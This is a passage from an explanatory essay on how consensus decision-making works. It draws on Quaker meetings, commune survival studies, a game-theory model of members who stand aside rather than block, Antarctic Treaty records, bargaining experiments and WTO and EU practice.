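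Swiss parties cannot get shared values by sorting, because no party can expel another's voters. The Jura left the canton of Bern, but it stayed in Switzerland. The parties have still shared the government since the nineteenth century. If consensus needed shared values, and groups usually got them by sorting, Switzerland should have the weakest consensus of the three cases.

### What the communes can and cannot show

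Communes, whose members live together and share work or property, have supplied most of the statistics on whether beliefs keep a group together. Hundreds formed in the United States in the nineteenth century, and most soon failed. *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) used 83 of them to test the costly signalling theory of religion. According to this theory, following a demanding ritual or taboo shows that a member is committed, because someone who only wants free meals will not put up with it. The remaining members can then trust each other to do their share of the work.

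Sosis and Bressler compared the constraints and rituals each commune imposed on its members with how long the commune lasted. Religious communes demanded more of their members than secular ones did, and the religious communes that demanded the most lasted longer. Secular communes with more requirements did not last longer, although a secular commune could ban alcohol just as easily as a religious one.

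The secular result counts against the idea that sacrifice alone binds people together. Sosis thinks religious rules are easier to keep because believers don't expect proof of their benefits. But some of the causation may run the other way. A commune that lasts has more years to add rules, and its members may accept them because they are already committed.

Earlier researchers had found large differences in survival between religious and secular communes. In one study of 143 American communes founded between 1776 and 1900, 63% of the religious ones lasted ten years, compared with 17% of the secular ones. In *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, the sociologists Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006) pointed out that such comparisons ignored other differences between the two groups, and tried to account for them using modern data.

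Bader and colleagues took 550 communes from a 1995 directory and checked which still existed in 2000 by searching later directories and telephone listings, and by writing to the 151 they could not trace. They found out what had happened to 454, of which 85 had disbanded. Of the religious communes, 86% had survived, against 78% of the others. Religion no longer had a statistically significant effect on survival in a regression on the 233 communes with complete data, which controlled for size, age, land ownership, leadership, location, shared meals, shared income and joining fees.

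| Characteristic | Effect on the odds of surviving from 1995 to 2000 |
|---|---|
| Owns its land | 2.5 times as high |
| Twice as many members | about 1.4 times as high |
| One year older | about 8% higher |
| Has a religious path | about 1.5 times as high, but not statistically significant |

The figures for size and religion are exponentials of the published coefficients. With only 233 communes, a non-significant effect of 1.5 could mean no effect or quite a large one, so the finding that religion has no direct effect is weaker than it sounds. Age is also a questionable control. The religious communes were about three and a half years older on average, and if religion helped them reach that age, controlling for age removes some of religion's effect.

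None of these studies recorded how the communes made decisions. The closest measure in the modern sample is whether a commune had a recognised leader. About two thirds had none, and they survived almost as often as the rest (82% against 86%). Earth Family, a Colorado farm that closed in 1999, listed "no protocol for conflict resolution" among the reasons in its survey reply. One such answer proves little, though it does concern how a commune handled disagreement.

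The nineteenth-century communes were even further from consensus. Few of them used it, and elders and eldresses led the Shakers, one of the longest-lived groups. Bader and colleagues cite an argument that religious communes last because members accept a hierarchy of religious competence. If so, their survival would be evidence that authority, rather than agreement, helps groups last. At most, the commune studies support the view that membership requiring sacrifice keeps committed people together.

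Researchers also have to decide what counts as survival. A commune that abandons consensus for a leader and carries on for fifty years counts as a success in these data. Philadelphia Yearly Meeting would count as a failure because it split in two in 1827, although both halves continued to make decisions without voting.

### The Senate, the United Nations and the boardroom

Sheeran concluded that the Quaker method was almost the opposite of unanimous consent in bodies such as the US Senate and the United Nations. Several of his fellow graduate students had assumed it would resemble the Senate's practice, and some Friends had also suggested a resemblance, usually to the United Nations.

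Unanimous consent in the Senate is a clear example of consensus that comes from small stakes. It typically saves time on business that nobody opposes, and a senator only has to check that a measure does not harm his own interests or those of his constituents.

United Nations committees look similar from outside because the chairman announces approval when no one objects, but the stakes may not be small. Sheeran explains that governments often privately reach compromises that contradict their declared policies. Approving these without a vote lets each government get what it needs without going on record as having changed its position.

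A third comparison came from a Friend who knew a Philadelphia corporation whose board nearly always agreed. Another Friend, who sat on several boards, was unimpressed. He said that directors choose a management team and back it until enough of them want to replace it. Before then, a yes vote only means that a director lacks the votes to win.

Sheeran thinks Quaker unity requires members to move from their own point of view to the group's and to help make the decision work, and that none of these bodies requires either. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets the Quaker ideal against other people's habits. Sheeran himself met Friends who stayed away from a meeting to avoid having to object, and plenty of Quaker business presumably passes because nobody minds. But senators and diplomats have no obligation to take up anyone else's viewpoint, while a Friend who refuses to do so risks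 her standing in the meeting. Sheeran's contrast is about what members may expect of one another, so it holds even when some Friends fall short.

### Which claim fits which institution

Loyalty to the group is the explanation that best fits Quaker unity, helped by the sorting of who joins and stays. Small stakes don't explain it well, because Friends don't always find small matters easier to agree on. One meeting's burial ground caused more trouble than a relief committee's shipments to North Vietnam. Shared belief doesn't fully explain it either, because the mostly non-Quaker faculty at Swarthmore decided in much the same way.

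The recent separations over same-sex relationships are evidence against loyalty as an explanation. Friends who had worshipped in the same yearly meeting for decades chose to divide it. They behaved like a member who places a fixed value on belonging and lets proposals pass until her objection to one outweighs that value.

Most of the Swiss Federal Council's business is probably uncontested, so small stakes explain most of its agreement. They don't explain the decisions that have kept the parties together, such as the 2019 package on tax and pensions. Shared values explain less, because Catholics and Protestants shared the government long before their hostility faded, and the governing parties now disagree in most parliamentary votes. A common loyalty to Switzerland probably helped, but the Social Democrats still had no seat until the Second World War.

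In ringi, many managers add their seals because the proposal matters little to them. Small stakes don't explain why the document circulates, though, since proposals that need twenty seals tend to affect several departments. Those departments belong to the same company, and managers who expect to spend their whole careers there gain if it does well. A president who promotes his own directors can also select for agreement more thoroughly than a Quaker meeting can.

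Mansbridge observes that an external threat can persuade citizens, for a while, that only their common interests count. Common interests should then have made agreement easiest for Japanese officials during the war. But Ayukawa Gisuke, the industrialist from Manchuria, still had to go from ministry to ministry in Tokyo every year.

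## Why do members who could block a decision usually let it pass?

A member who stands to lose a good deal from a proposal, and has no great attachment to the group, may still say nothing because she will later want the others to let one of her own proposals through. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) models this choice for groups with a consensus rule and compares the model with the records of the meetings that govern Antarctica.

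### What a block gains and what it costs

Suppose a member is considering a proposal that nobody else means to block. She can support it, stand aside or block it. Let h measure how much she favours it, with h negative if she opposes it. Taking a public position for or against it lowers her payoff by s, through effort or exposure, and blocking lowers it by a further v. She gains b whenever the group reaches a decision.

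Standing aside therefore gives her b. Supporting gives her h − s + b, which is better only if h is greater than s. Blocking gives her −h − s − v, because she has the satisfaction of opposing something she dislikes but loses the benefit of a decision. Her immediate gain from blocking instead of standing aside is

G = −h − s − v − b.

She also has to think about later rounds. Let L be how much better off she will be in the future if she lets this proposal pass than if she blocks it. She gives L less than its full weight, for two reasons. A payoff in the next round is worth only a fraction d of the same payoff now, and there is only a probability p that another round will happen. The weight is w = d × p. A member who doesn't actively support the proposal stands aside as long as

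G ≤ w × L.

A member shows restraint when G is positive but no greater than w × L. She would gain by blocking the decision today, but she lets it pass because of what she would lose later.

The paper's illustration uses s = 0.5, v = 0.25 and b = 0.5, which gives G = −h − 1.25. Four members with different opinions would then behave as follows.

| Her opinion (h) | Gain from blocking now (G) | What she does |
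|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −2.05 | Supports the proposal openly |
| 0.3 | −1.55 | Stands aside, because speaking up costs more than it is worth to her |
| −1 | −0.25 | Stands aside, because a block would not pay even today |
| −2 | 0.75 | Stands aside if w × L is at least 0.75, and otherwise blocks |

Three of the four members may say nothing, though one mildly favours the proposal and another strongly opposes it. Only the member in the last row needs to expect future dealings with the group to stay silent. If she expects those dealings to be more valuable, L rises and she becomes less likely to block, although her opinion of the proposal hasn't changed.

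A block can also hide opinions. If opponents care only whether the proposal passes and gain nothing from taking a stand, then once one of them blocks it, the others have no reason to take on the burden of blocking it too. The minutes then list one objector even if there were five.

### Why the least willing member sets the limit

Proposals can also ask for more or less. Let x, between 0 and 1, be the size of the demand, and let g be what a member loses for each unit of it. The largest demand she will let pass is then

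(b + v + w × L) / g.

The group can adopt only what its least willing member will let pass, so counting opponents doesn't predict the outcome. Suppose nineteen of a group's twenty members dislike a proposal, but all twenty would let a demand of 0.8 through. The proposal passes at 0.8. If nineteen members of another group are delighted but the twentieth will accept no more than 0.3, the proposal passes at only 0.3.

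If members accepted or refused independently, every extra member would make agreement less likely. Here an extra member makes no difference unless she is less willing to agree than everyone already in the group, although a larger group is more likely to include such a person.

### How far can the future stretch a member's patience?

Van Elteren and Kleshnina derive the exact limit for two members who take turns proposing. If a proposal of size x passes, the proposer gains x and the responder loses x. If the responder blocks it, she loses c. If she blocks, or if the proposer asks for anything other than the agreed x, the two pass only resolutions worth nothing to either from then on.

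A responder who stands aside loses x now. She gains x in the next round, when it is her turn to propose, then loses x again, and so on. Each round counts for d times as much as the one before it, so her total is

−x + dx − d²x + d³x − … = −x / (1 + d).

A responder who blocks loses c once and gets nothing afterwards. She stands aside if x / (1 + d) is no more than c, which means that demands pass up to

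x = c(1 + d).

With c = 0.5 and d = 0.8, the largest demand she will accept is 0.9. At that demand, she loses 0.9 / 1.8 = 0.5 by standing aside, the same as she would lose by blocking. If she cared nothing about the future, she would accept at most 0.5, so the prospect of her own turn accounts for the other 0.4.

If blocking does her no immediate harm, c is 0 and so is the limit on the loss she will accept, however patient she is. Future decisions can at most double the loss she would accept just to avoid that harm. This is because a proposal in this game only moves value from one member to the other, so they gain nothing overall by agreeing.

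Many agreements help one side more than they hurt the other. Suppose a proposal gives its proposer 0.9 and takes 0.5 from the responder, and blocking it carries no penalty except that cooperation ends. If the two swap roles in the next round, and that round is weighted by 0.8, the responder gets −0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.22 over the two rounds, and a similar gain every two rounds after that. She would therefore let the proposal pass. The bargain that gave Swiss Catholics a seat in government and the Radicals their railways probably resembled this game.

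### A punishment that nobody wants to carry out

The limit of 0.9 depends on a threat that the next proposer has no reason to carry out. After a block, she is supposed to offer an empty resolution and get nothing, but she could demand 0.4 instead. The responder would rather lose 0.4 by accepting than lose 0.5 by blocking, since under the threat no response of hers will restore cooperation. The proposer therefore gains 0.4 by not carrying out the punishment.

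A responder who expects this has less to fear from blocking. Suppose both members expect to go on taking turns with demands of 0.5 after a block. If she blocks the demand of 0.9, she loses 0.5 now but gets some of it back from the next round on, so her total loss is 0.5 / 1.8, or about 0.28. She would lose 0.5 by standing aside, so she blocks.

The two members can still agree when they are free to propose milder terms. They can pass a demand of 0.5 in every round without any threat, but they can no longer hold each other to larger sacrifices. To do that, they would have to limit their own choices, for example by allowing only the original demand or an empty resolution, setting a minimum size for proposals, or charging a member who changes the agreed terms.

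Most consensus groups instead amend proposals freely. By this argument, they should often reach agreement, but on fairly modest things, and should find it hard to punish a member who objects too much.

### Agreement among learners

In game theorists' strict sense, a rule is credible if no member could gain by breaking it in any situation, including ones that never arise. Van Elteren and Kleshnina tested whether simple learning programs would find credible rules by trial and error.

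Pairs of programs took turns proposing either a modest demand of 0.25 or a large one of 1. The responder preferred the modest demand and would gain 0.15 by blocking the large one instead of standing aside. Blocking a large demand in ordinary play led to a round of revision, where only the modest demand was available. Any other block led to a punishment phase, in which each agreement had a 65% chance of returning the pair to ordinary play. Each program kept a running estimate of the reward from each action and mostly chose the actions with higher estimates.

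The researchers trained 1,000 pairs of programs for two million rounds at each of many settings. In the setting they examined most closely, where a relationship lasted 24 rounds on average, the pairs ended up agreeing in 95.1% of rounds. The researchers then treated each program's most likely action in every situation as its rule and checked whether either program could gain by breaking its rule. In 88.9% of pairs, neither could gain in the situations that arise when both follow their rules, but the figure fell to 0.3% when the researchers checked every possible situation.

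Most of the profitable breaches were in punishment, revision, or responses to proposals that the pair didn't usually make. The programs had little experience of these, since punishment made up only 0.1% of the final rounds. To see what a quarrel would do, the researchers restarted each trained pair in the punishment phase and let it keep learning for 2,000 rounds. The rules for punishment changed in 28.1% of the programs, compared with fewer than 0.1% in a comparison group that had no quarrel. Yet over the last 1,000 rounds, proposals passed with a member standing aside 83.5% of the time in both groups, so the rate of agreement alone would not have revealed the change.

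How bad this looks depends on the settings. When the programs began with higher estimates of the rewards from their actions, they agreed less often, in 76.6% of rounds, but 38% to 39% of pairs had fully credible rules. When the researchers trained 100 of the original pairs for a hundred times as long, the share with credible rules rose from none to 26%. But even the original two million rounds far exceed the number of meetings a committee would hold.

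The prospect of a long relationship can also weaken a threat directly. Under one rule, a responder stands aside on large demands in ordinary play but blocks them during punishment. That rule is credible only if relationships last between about 1.3 and 1.5 rounds on average. In longer ones, a responder does better by reconciling than by continuing the punishment. Even within that range, none of 900 pairs that started from scratch learned the rule and kept it, and all 600 pairs that started with it had dropped it within 300 rounds.

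Punishment works better when the two members have unequal roles. Suppose that during punishment one member keeps making large demands and blocks the other's demands, while the other asks for little and gives way. The first member then loses nothing by punishing, so she is willing to do it, and the rule stays credible in longer relationships. Restraint may therefore be easiest to enforce where one member has an advantage over the other.

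The programs were much simpler than people, each group had only two, and the payoffs came from no real institution. A failed check means only that some breach would benefit whoever committed it, not that anyone is likely to try it. But the programs stood aside because doing so had brought good payoffs in the situations they had encountered, which shows that steady agreement can arise without loyalty or a sound calculation of what a block would bring.

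### What the Antarctic records show

The states that run Antarctica disagree about who, if anyone, owns it, but they have governed it by consensus for more than sixty years through the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting. Twenty-nine states, called Consultative Parties, can take part in its decisions, and any of them present can block a substantive decision.

A state that wants the meeting to act submits a working paper. Van Elteren and Kleshnina collected the 1,595 working papers submitted between 1991 and 2025 and sorted them by title. They classed a paper as a proposal to change an existing arrangement if its title had words such as "revision", "amendment" or "updated management plan", and as a proposal for a new one if it had words such as "designation", "establishment" or "new". They excluded reports, procedural papers, papers whose titles fitted neither group, and papers that were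 withdrawn or had no clear outcome. That left 366 papers, of which 276 were amendments and 90 were new proposals.

A paper counted as adopted if the meeting that received it adopted at least one of the main formal instruments it asked for, even with changes. By this measure, the meeting adopted 80% of the amendments at once (220 of 276), but only 38% of the new proposals. Some of this 42-point gap arises because the two groups differed in subject, period and part of the agenda. Comparing papers that were similar in these respects reduced the gap to 28 points, with a 95% interval of 17 to 41.

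The meeting, like a Quaker meeting, mostly postpones what it cannot settle. It postponed 30% of the new proposals or referred them elsewhere, and agreed to another 24% without adopting an instrument. It recorded a failure to agree on only 7% of the new proposals, compared with 2% of amendments.

Many of the delayed proposals were adopted later. Among papers that asked for an instrument and had a traceable history, 97% of amendments and 83% of new proposals had produced one within two meetings. After adjustment, the gap at that point was about 10 points, with an interval of 1 to 20. Two other ways of matching papers to later decisions gave gaps of 8 and 5 points, and both intervals included zero. The evidence that new proposals take longer is much stronger than the evidence that they fail more often.

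Van Elteren and Kleshnina attribute the gap between amendments and new proposals to the size of the demand. An amendment asks for a small change to something every party has already accepted, so it may stay within what each will tolerate. If it fails, the old arrangement usually stays in force, whereas if a new proposal fails, the parties keep whatever they had before, which may suit a single opponent. The two write that consensus can "keep producing agreement on what already exists, while new protection waits".

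They also list other explanations that the data cannot rule out. The treaty's environmental rules require regular reviews of management plans, so many amendments are routine. New proposals may be broader or set precedents. Only arrangements that have already passed can be amended, so amendments concern subjects on which the parties have shown they can agree.

The data are also imperfect, since titles are a rough guide to content and a proposal submitted three times counts as three papers. Language models did much of the reading of the meeting reports, although the researchers checked 124 doubtful cases against the source passages. The researchers noticed the pattern in the records before they measured it, so the comparison is not an independent test of their model. The gap is also weak evidence of restraint in particular, because small demands would pass more easily even if nobody thought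 about the next meeting.

The history of individual proposals shows more clearly who gave way. In 2022 every member but one of the Antarctic Treaty's environmental committee supported special protection for the emperor penguin, but the committee could not recommend it. In 2025 China, which opposed the special protection, co-sponsored a revised management plan for one penguin colony, at Amanda Bay, and the treaty meeting adopted it. In May 2026 China again called protection of the whole species premature, Russia backed it, and the meeting agreed to continue considering the matter at the next one.

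Some blocked proposals have returned in smaller form. In 2022 China and Russia objected to the expansion of two protected areas at sea. The United States went back to the original areas, lowered their upper boundary to 20 metres below the surface, and got the plan through by 2024. The 2016 agreement on a large protected area in the Ross Sea also followed several rounds of changes. A similar plan for East Antarctica shrank from seven areas to three between 2012 and 2015 but was still a draft in 2025.

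States that let a decision pass may also fail to carry it out. The meeting agreed on rules about insurance for tourism in 2004, liability for environmental damage in 2005 and passenger landings in 2009, but none has entered into force. A government that doesn't want to be seen blocking a measure can let it pass and then never approve it at home, although the records don't show that this is the reason for the delay. Van Elteren and Kleshnina's main model ends when a proposal is adopted, so it doesn't cover governments that withhold approval afterwards.

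### Why let anyone block at all?

If members hold back to preserve future cooperation, they might as well decide by majority vote and comply when they lose. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) examines whether states would comply, given that no outside authority can force them to obey a majority.

Suppose five states consider a series of joint projects, each of which needs all five to take part. A project that goes ahead gives each state a benefit of 1 and costs it either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. Only the state itself knows its cost. Before the states learn their costs, the best rule for all of them is to go ahead whenever three or more are in favour. This gives each state an average gain of about 0.094 per project. Requiring unanimity gives only 0.016, because all five are rarely in favour at once.

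A state with a cost of 1.5 loses 0.5 by taking part and can avoid that loss by staying out. If the others then end all cooperation, it loses 0.094 in every later round. With a discount factor of d, those later losses are worth 0.094 × d / (1 − d) today, which outweighs the 0.5 only if d is at least 0.84.

If d is lower, raising the quota to four out of five doesn't help. An outvoted state still saves 0.5 by staying out, and the cooperation it puts at risk is worth less under the higher quota, so d would have to be at least 0.89 for it to comply. Only unanimity removes the temptation to stay out, because no state ever has to act against its own interest. Maggi and Morelli show that, in their model generally, the best rule members will respect is the ideal majority rule if they value the future enough, and unanimity otherwise, never a quota in between.

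Buchanan and Tullock defended unanimity as protection against being outvoted. In this theory, organisations fall back on unanimity when nobody can make the losers comply. The theory predicts majority voting where governments are stable and the organisation takes many decisions, since both raise d, the weight members give to the future. At middling values of d, it predicts unanimity for sensitive matters and majority voting for technical ones, which is roughly how the European Union divides them. It also predicts that organisations may move from unanimity to majority voting as they grow, but never the reverse. Payments to the losers make majority voting easier to sustain, unless members care very little about the future.

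Another prediction, which is counterintuitive, is that members with similar preferences are more likely to use majority voting, because they gain more from cooperating and would lose more by wrecking that cooperation.

As in the two-member game, the punishment in this theory is hard to sustain, because once a state has defected, all the others would be better off resuming cooperation than continuing the punishment. Maggi and Morelli suggest expelling the defector instead, which would hurt it just as much and do the remaining members little harm. Quakers did something similar when they disowned members who would not free their slaves.

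The two theories are hard to reconcile, because members refrain from blocking when the future matters a great deal, and that is also when they could have sustained majority voting. A group that keeps consensus in those conditions must have some other reason for doing so. One possible reason is that standing aside lets consensus work much like majority voting on most questions, while a member who would lose far more than usual can still block. This would not help in the five-state example, where every opponent loses the same 0.5. It could help a lot where losses vary widely, provided that members don't exaggerate theirs.

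The theory of self-enforcing votes explains little about the three main cases. Swiss law binds the losers of a vote, and a Japanese company can give orders. The theory fits the colonial Massachusetts towns better, because they had few means of compelling anyone. Quakers cannot compel anyone either, but they are stable, meet often and think fairly alike. Under the theory, those traits should have led them to majority voting, yet they have refused to vote for more than three centuries.

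### Calculation, manners or habit

The rival explanation is that members hold back because blocking is considered inappropriate. Krick describes consensus as a rule that groups often enforce without writing it down. Members learn what behaviour is appropriate, and those who break the rule lose the others' respect or meet hostility later. Pressing for a vote while the others are still looking for a compromise is a typical breach. She expects such breaches mostly from members who are very inexperienced, bold or powerful, or who are socially independent of the group.

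Much of this would fit into the model of support, standing aside and blocking. A member who blocks loses respect, and later hostility is part of the future loss L. A member who holds back only because the others would punish her is still calculating. The two explanations differ over a member who could block without losing anything, now or later, and still doesn't.

This happens most clearly when a member is about to leave. If she knows this is her last meeting, L is zero, and a calculating member blocks whenever blocking would benefit her that day. If everybody knows when the group itself will dissolve, members can start blocking even earlier. Nobody will hold back at the last meeting, so nobody gains by holding back at the one before it, and so on. A member who thinks blocking is wrong should behave at her last meeting much as she did at her first. Researchers could test this with Friends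 who are moving away, or with governments that have announced they are leaving a treaty.

Another test is to let members object anonymously, as in a lodge that votes with black balls, so that the others cannot punish them. Blocks should become more common if fear of punishment was preventing them, and stay rare if members themselves disapprove of blocking. The test is imperfect because a block can also damage cooperation for the whole group, so a member who depends on that cooperation might hold back even in secret.

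Members' reactions to a block can also help show whether a norm discourages blocking. According to Krick's sources, a supposed rule doesn't exist if members regularly see somebody break it and never react. If there is a norm, even members who had no stake in the proposal should object to the block, whereas someone who only wants to protect her own bargains has little reason to punish a block that didn't harm her.

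The learning programs suggest a third possibility, that members let decisions pass out of habit. The programs followed no norms of courtesy, and many of their rules would have worked badly in a quarrel. Members who have always stood aside may never have learned the consequences of a block, and may overestimate or underestimate them. If so, a first serious quarrel should change how they respond to the next one, even if the rate of agreement soon recovers.

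Better minutes would help researchers estimate how many decisions pass by apparent consensus. Suppose a group has passed 100 decisions, and its minutes record that somebody stood aside on 10 and that every member spoke in favour of 30. Between 10% and 70% of the decisions must then have passed by apparent consensus. If the minutes also named those who stood aside and gave their reasons, researchers could follow the same member from one decision to the next.

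Russia's behaviour in the Antarctic meetings shows how hard it is to separate the explanations, even with fuller records. Its recorded statements of disagreement increased after 2022 relative to those of other parties, as one would expect if it had come to value future cooperation less. But some of those statements were reservations that did not block adoption, so Russia was still letting through decisions it had criticised. It may have calculated that a reservation would have milder consequences for it than a block, or it may have been following a norm against blocking that remained after the goodwill had gone.

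## How does bargaining before the meeting shape the result?

A member may stand aside at a meeting because of earlier bargaining rather than restraint. The others may have rewritten the proposal the week before to suit her, or she may have asked for changes, got none, and learned in private the consequences she would face for blocking it. Ringi drafters do most of their persuading in private, through nemawashi, and Swiss ministries consult likely opponents before a bill reaches parliament.

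### What a conversation can do that a vote cannot

After a vote, a group knows who accepts a proposal but not how much anyone cares about it. Suppose three villages are considering a road and a library, and can build only what all three agree to.

| | Village A | Village B | Village C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | +6 | −2 | +1 |
| Library | −3 | +5 | +1 |
| Both | +3 | +3 | +2 |

If the villages take the projects one at a time, B blocks the road, A blocks the library and nothing gets built. As a package, the two projects leave every village better off. To find the package, somebody has to learn, by talking to people, that B wants the library much more than it minds the road. A majority vote would also have approved both projects, since C favours each of them. But it would have approved a project that gave A and C a benefit of 1 each and left B worse off by 10, too.

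People don't always tell the truth in these talks. B's mayor could claim that the road would cost his village 6, which would make the package look like a loss of 1 for B, and A might then offer money to bring B in. If A's mayor doesn't believe the claim and B's mayor won't drop it, neither project goes ahead.

Private talks also make it easier to back down. A minister who has told only a colleague that she will never accept a tax can accept half of it more easily than one who has told journalists. The person proposing the idea, such as a ringi drafter, can back down more easily too.

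The same privacy hides how people came to agree. B may have accepted the road because A promised to support the library, or because A's mayor mentioned that B gets its water from A. In both cases the minutes would show that nobody objected. Suppose the road would leave B worse off by 5 and losing the water would leave it worse off by 8. B accepts the road, while a village with the same veto but its own wells would have blocked it. Buchanan and Tullock's claim that external costs fall to zero under unanimity assumes that a village loses nothing by blocking.

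### Strangers dividing money

Economists have tested the theory of holdouts by paying strangers to divide a pot of money. Most use a game that David Baron and John Ferejohn proposed in 1989. A computer picks one player at random to suggest a division, and the others accept or reject it. If enough accept, each player receives their suggested share. If not, the pot shrinks and the computer picks a proposer again.

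Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, ran a bargaining experiment with 48 Oxford students. Groups of three divided £20, which shrank by 10% after each failed proposal. Some groups needed two votes to pass a division and others needed all three. The students played 15 times for money, with new partners each time.

In theory the first proposal should always pass. A member who rejects it can expect a third of a pot that has shrunk to 90% of its size, so she should accept anything above 30%. Under majority rule the proposer gives one partner about 30%, keeps 70% and leaves the third member with nothing. Under unanimity the proposer needs both of the others to accept, so she gives each about 30% and keeps 40%.

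In Miller and Vanberg's experiment, proposals failed more than twice as often under unanimity as under majority rule. That could have happened just because three people had to agree instead of two, but individuals were also tougher. Students accepted about 90% of offers above a 31% share under either rule. When the offer was close to 30%, they rejected 64% under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. Buchanan and Tullock predicted this, since the others can go ahead without a stubborn member only under majority rule.

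Students gained little by holding out. In 22 cases under unanimity, a student rejected a proposal that the computer then selected to count. These students had been offered 28% of the pot on average and were offered 32% in the next round. But the delay had cut the pot from £20 to £18, so their average offer rose only from about £5.60 to about £5.76.

Unanimity did protect individual members. In the last ten games under majority rule, more than three quarters of proposals gave one member nothing. Under unanimity, nearly all proposals gave each member at least 30%.

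Later experiments varied the size of the group, the procedure and the chance to talk. Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, compared groups of three dividing £20 with groups of seven dividing £50. The pot halved each time a proposal failed. Tremewan and Vanberg (2018), in *Voting rules in multilateral bargaining*, had groups of three in Vienna divide €30 without taking turns. Members could click on any division at any moment, while the pot shrank by 10% every ten seconds. The game ended when enough members had kept the same division selected for five seconds.

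Agranov and Tergiman (2018), in *Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity*, kept the turn-taking but, in half the sessions, let members type messages to the whole group or to individuals until the proposer submitted a division. Groups of five students in California divided 250 tokens, worth $5, and lost 20% of the pot each time a proposal failed.

| Experiment | Members | Delay under majority rule | Delay under unanimity |
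|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and Vanberg, first experiment | 3 | 13% | 30% |
| Miller and Vanberg, second experiment | 3 | 12% | 26% |
| Miller and Vanberg, second experiment | 7 | 25% | 33% |
| Tremewan and Vanberg | 3 | 25% | 46% |
| Agranov and Tergiman, no talk | 5 | – | 44% |
| Agranov and Tergiman, free talk | 5 | – | 7% |

Miller and Vanberg count a delay when a first-round proposal fails, while Tremewan and Vanberg count one when a group takes longer than ten seconds. Agranov and Tergiman's figures cover the last five of 15 games.

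Larger groups failed more often, but the increase was smaller than it would be if responders decided independently. Groups of three passed 74% of proposals, so each of the two responders would have accepted about 86% of the time if they decided independently. At that rate, six responders would all accept only 40% of the time, yet groups of seven passed 67% of proposals. Buchanan and Tullock expected unanimity to do more harm as groups grow. Here the gap between the two rules shrank from 14 points in the small groups to 8 in the large ones, although a group of seven is still small.

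Agreement was still slower under unanimity when groups could make offers at any time. Groups in Vienna took 24 seconds on average under unanimity and 8 under majority rule, and lost 15% of the pot compared with 4%. Yet 90% of the unanimity games ended in an equal three-way split, so most of these groups lost money on the way to the same division.

Talking made a much bigger difference. In Agranov and Tergiman's experiment, groups that couldn't talk kept 85% of the pot and divided it equally 29% of the time, while groups that could talk kept 99% and divided it equally 95% of the time. The gap in the share kept appeared only with practice, since delays were rare in everyone's first game. In the last five games, 80% of conversations included an appeal to fairness, such as a suggestion to give everyone 50 tokens, and 21% included a demand for the sender's own benefit.

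In 12 of the last 75 games with chat, the proposer submitted a division before anyone had written a message. More than 80% of these proposals were also equal splits, and more than 90% passed. By then people seem to have learned what the others would accept, so some of the benefit of talking carried over to games without any discussion.

The result also depends on whether the talk is public or private. Nearly all messages under unanimity went to the whole group, while most under majority rule were private. In Agranov and Tergiman (2014), *Communication in multilateral bargaining*, talking raised the proposer's share under majority rule, as members who could be left out competed for a place in the winning coalition by accepting less. *Durable Coalitions and Communication* reports a similar contrast in another bargaining experiment, where public talk produced more coalitions that included everyone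 and private talk produced more bare-majority coalitions.

These games leave out most of what makes consensus difficult in the Quaker, Swiss and Japanese cases. The players knew exactly what everyone wanted, which was money, and they could divide it as finely as they liked. They had no history with each other and no power over each other outside the game. Every player lost from delay, so nobody was content with the status quo, and no proposal could give anyone a negative payoff.

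Whether people split money equally depends on how they got it. In Merkel and Vanberg's *Multilateral bargaining with subjective claims under majority vs. unanimity rule*, subjects earned the pot by answering quiz questions. Under unanimity, they agreed on divisions between equal shares and shares in proportion to the points each had earned. Delay can be worthwhile when the pot is likely to grow, but according to *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, a majority may settle too early because its members fear being left out of a later deal.

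### Equal votes at the WTO

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have power over one another outside the meeting, even though a small exporting country has the same formal right to object as the United States. The WTO replaced the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in 1995 and kept its practice of deciding by consensus.

Steinberg (2003), in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, distinguishes two ways in which governments bargain in the GATT and WTO. In law-based bargaining they rely on their equal rights under the rules, so the result leaves every member better off and shares the gains roughly evenly. In power-based bargaining they use advantages outside the rules, such as the size of their markets, so the gains are uneven and some members may lose. He found that governments used law-based bargaining to launch rounds of trade talks, when the least was at stake, and power-based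 bargaining to close them, when the binding law was settled.

The Uruguay Round, which created the WTO, ended this way. The new package included rules on services and intellectual property that many developing countries had resisted. The United States and the European Community joined the new organisation and then left the old agreement, so a country that refused the package could no longer rely on the old terms with them.

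Suppose the old agreement is worth 10 a year to a small exporting country, the package is worth 6, and having no agreement with the large markets is worth 0. As long as the old agreement is available, the country's government should refuse the package. Once the large members leave the old agreement, a veto can no longer preserve its benefits, so the government has to choose between 6 and 0, and it signs.

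Steinberg also explains why powerful governments would keep a rule that gives everyone a veto. Bargaining under consensus shows them what the others want and will accept, and they use this information when setting the agenda. Talk reveals preferences at the WTO as it does among the three villages, but stronger members are better placed to use what they learn. He calls the practice "organized hypocrisy" because it lets governments honour the principle of sovereign equality while the results reflect differences in power.

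Steinberg's evidence comes from rounds that the United States and the European Community dominated. Developing countries have since formed coalitions. Patel (2007), in *New Faces in the Green Room*, studied how these coalitions gained them a say in the small, invitation-only meetings where WTO members work on difficult points. A coalition is harder to pressure because a large member would have to press many governments at once. The round that began in Doha in 2001 never produced the broad agreement its members had set out to reach. By then, weaker members may have been more able to use their vetoes, which may have contributed to the deadlock.

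A 2005 paper, *Decision making in the World Trade Organization*, argues that consensus gives members unequal influence because they are not equally able to sustain a veto. It proposes making clear to members that a vote could follow. That would weaken small countries' vetoes too, but those vetoes may be worth little if only large members can sustain them.

### Why ministers keep quiet in Brussels

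In the Council of the European Union, the national ministers who adopt EU laws keep quiet about their objections even when they have no veto. On most subjects the Council needs only a qualified majority, meaning a large majority of states that together represent most of the EU's population, so a minister who dislikes a law usually cannot stop it alone.

*Decisions made by consensus in the Council of the European Union* (Novak, 2014) reports that public voting records showed no opposition to about 80% of the Council's decisions. If the EU's 28 members at the time had decided independently, each would have had to agree with more than 99% of proposals to produce that figure. So either earlier bargaining had removed most objections, or ministers were not recording them.

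The figure predates Britain's departure in 2020 and may have changed since. Ławniczak's *The Practice of Consensus in the Council of the European Union* also finds that most decisions have no recorded opposition, and describes the practice as inefficient, unintended and "surprisingly stable".

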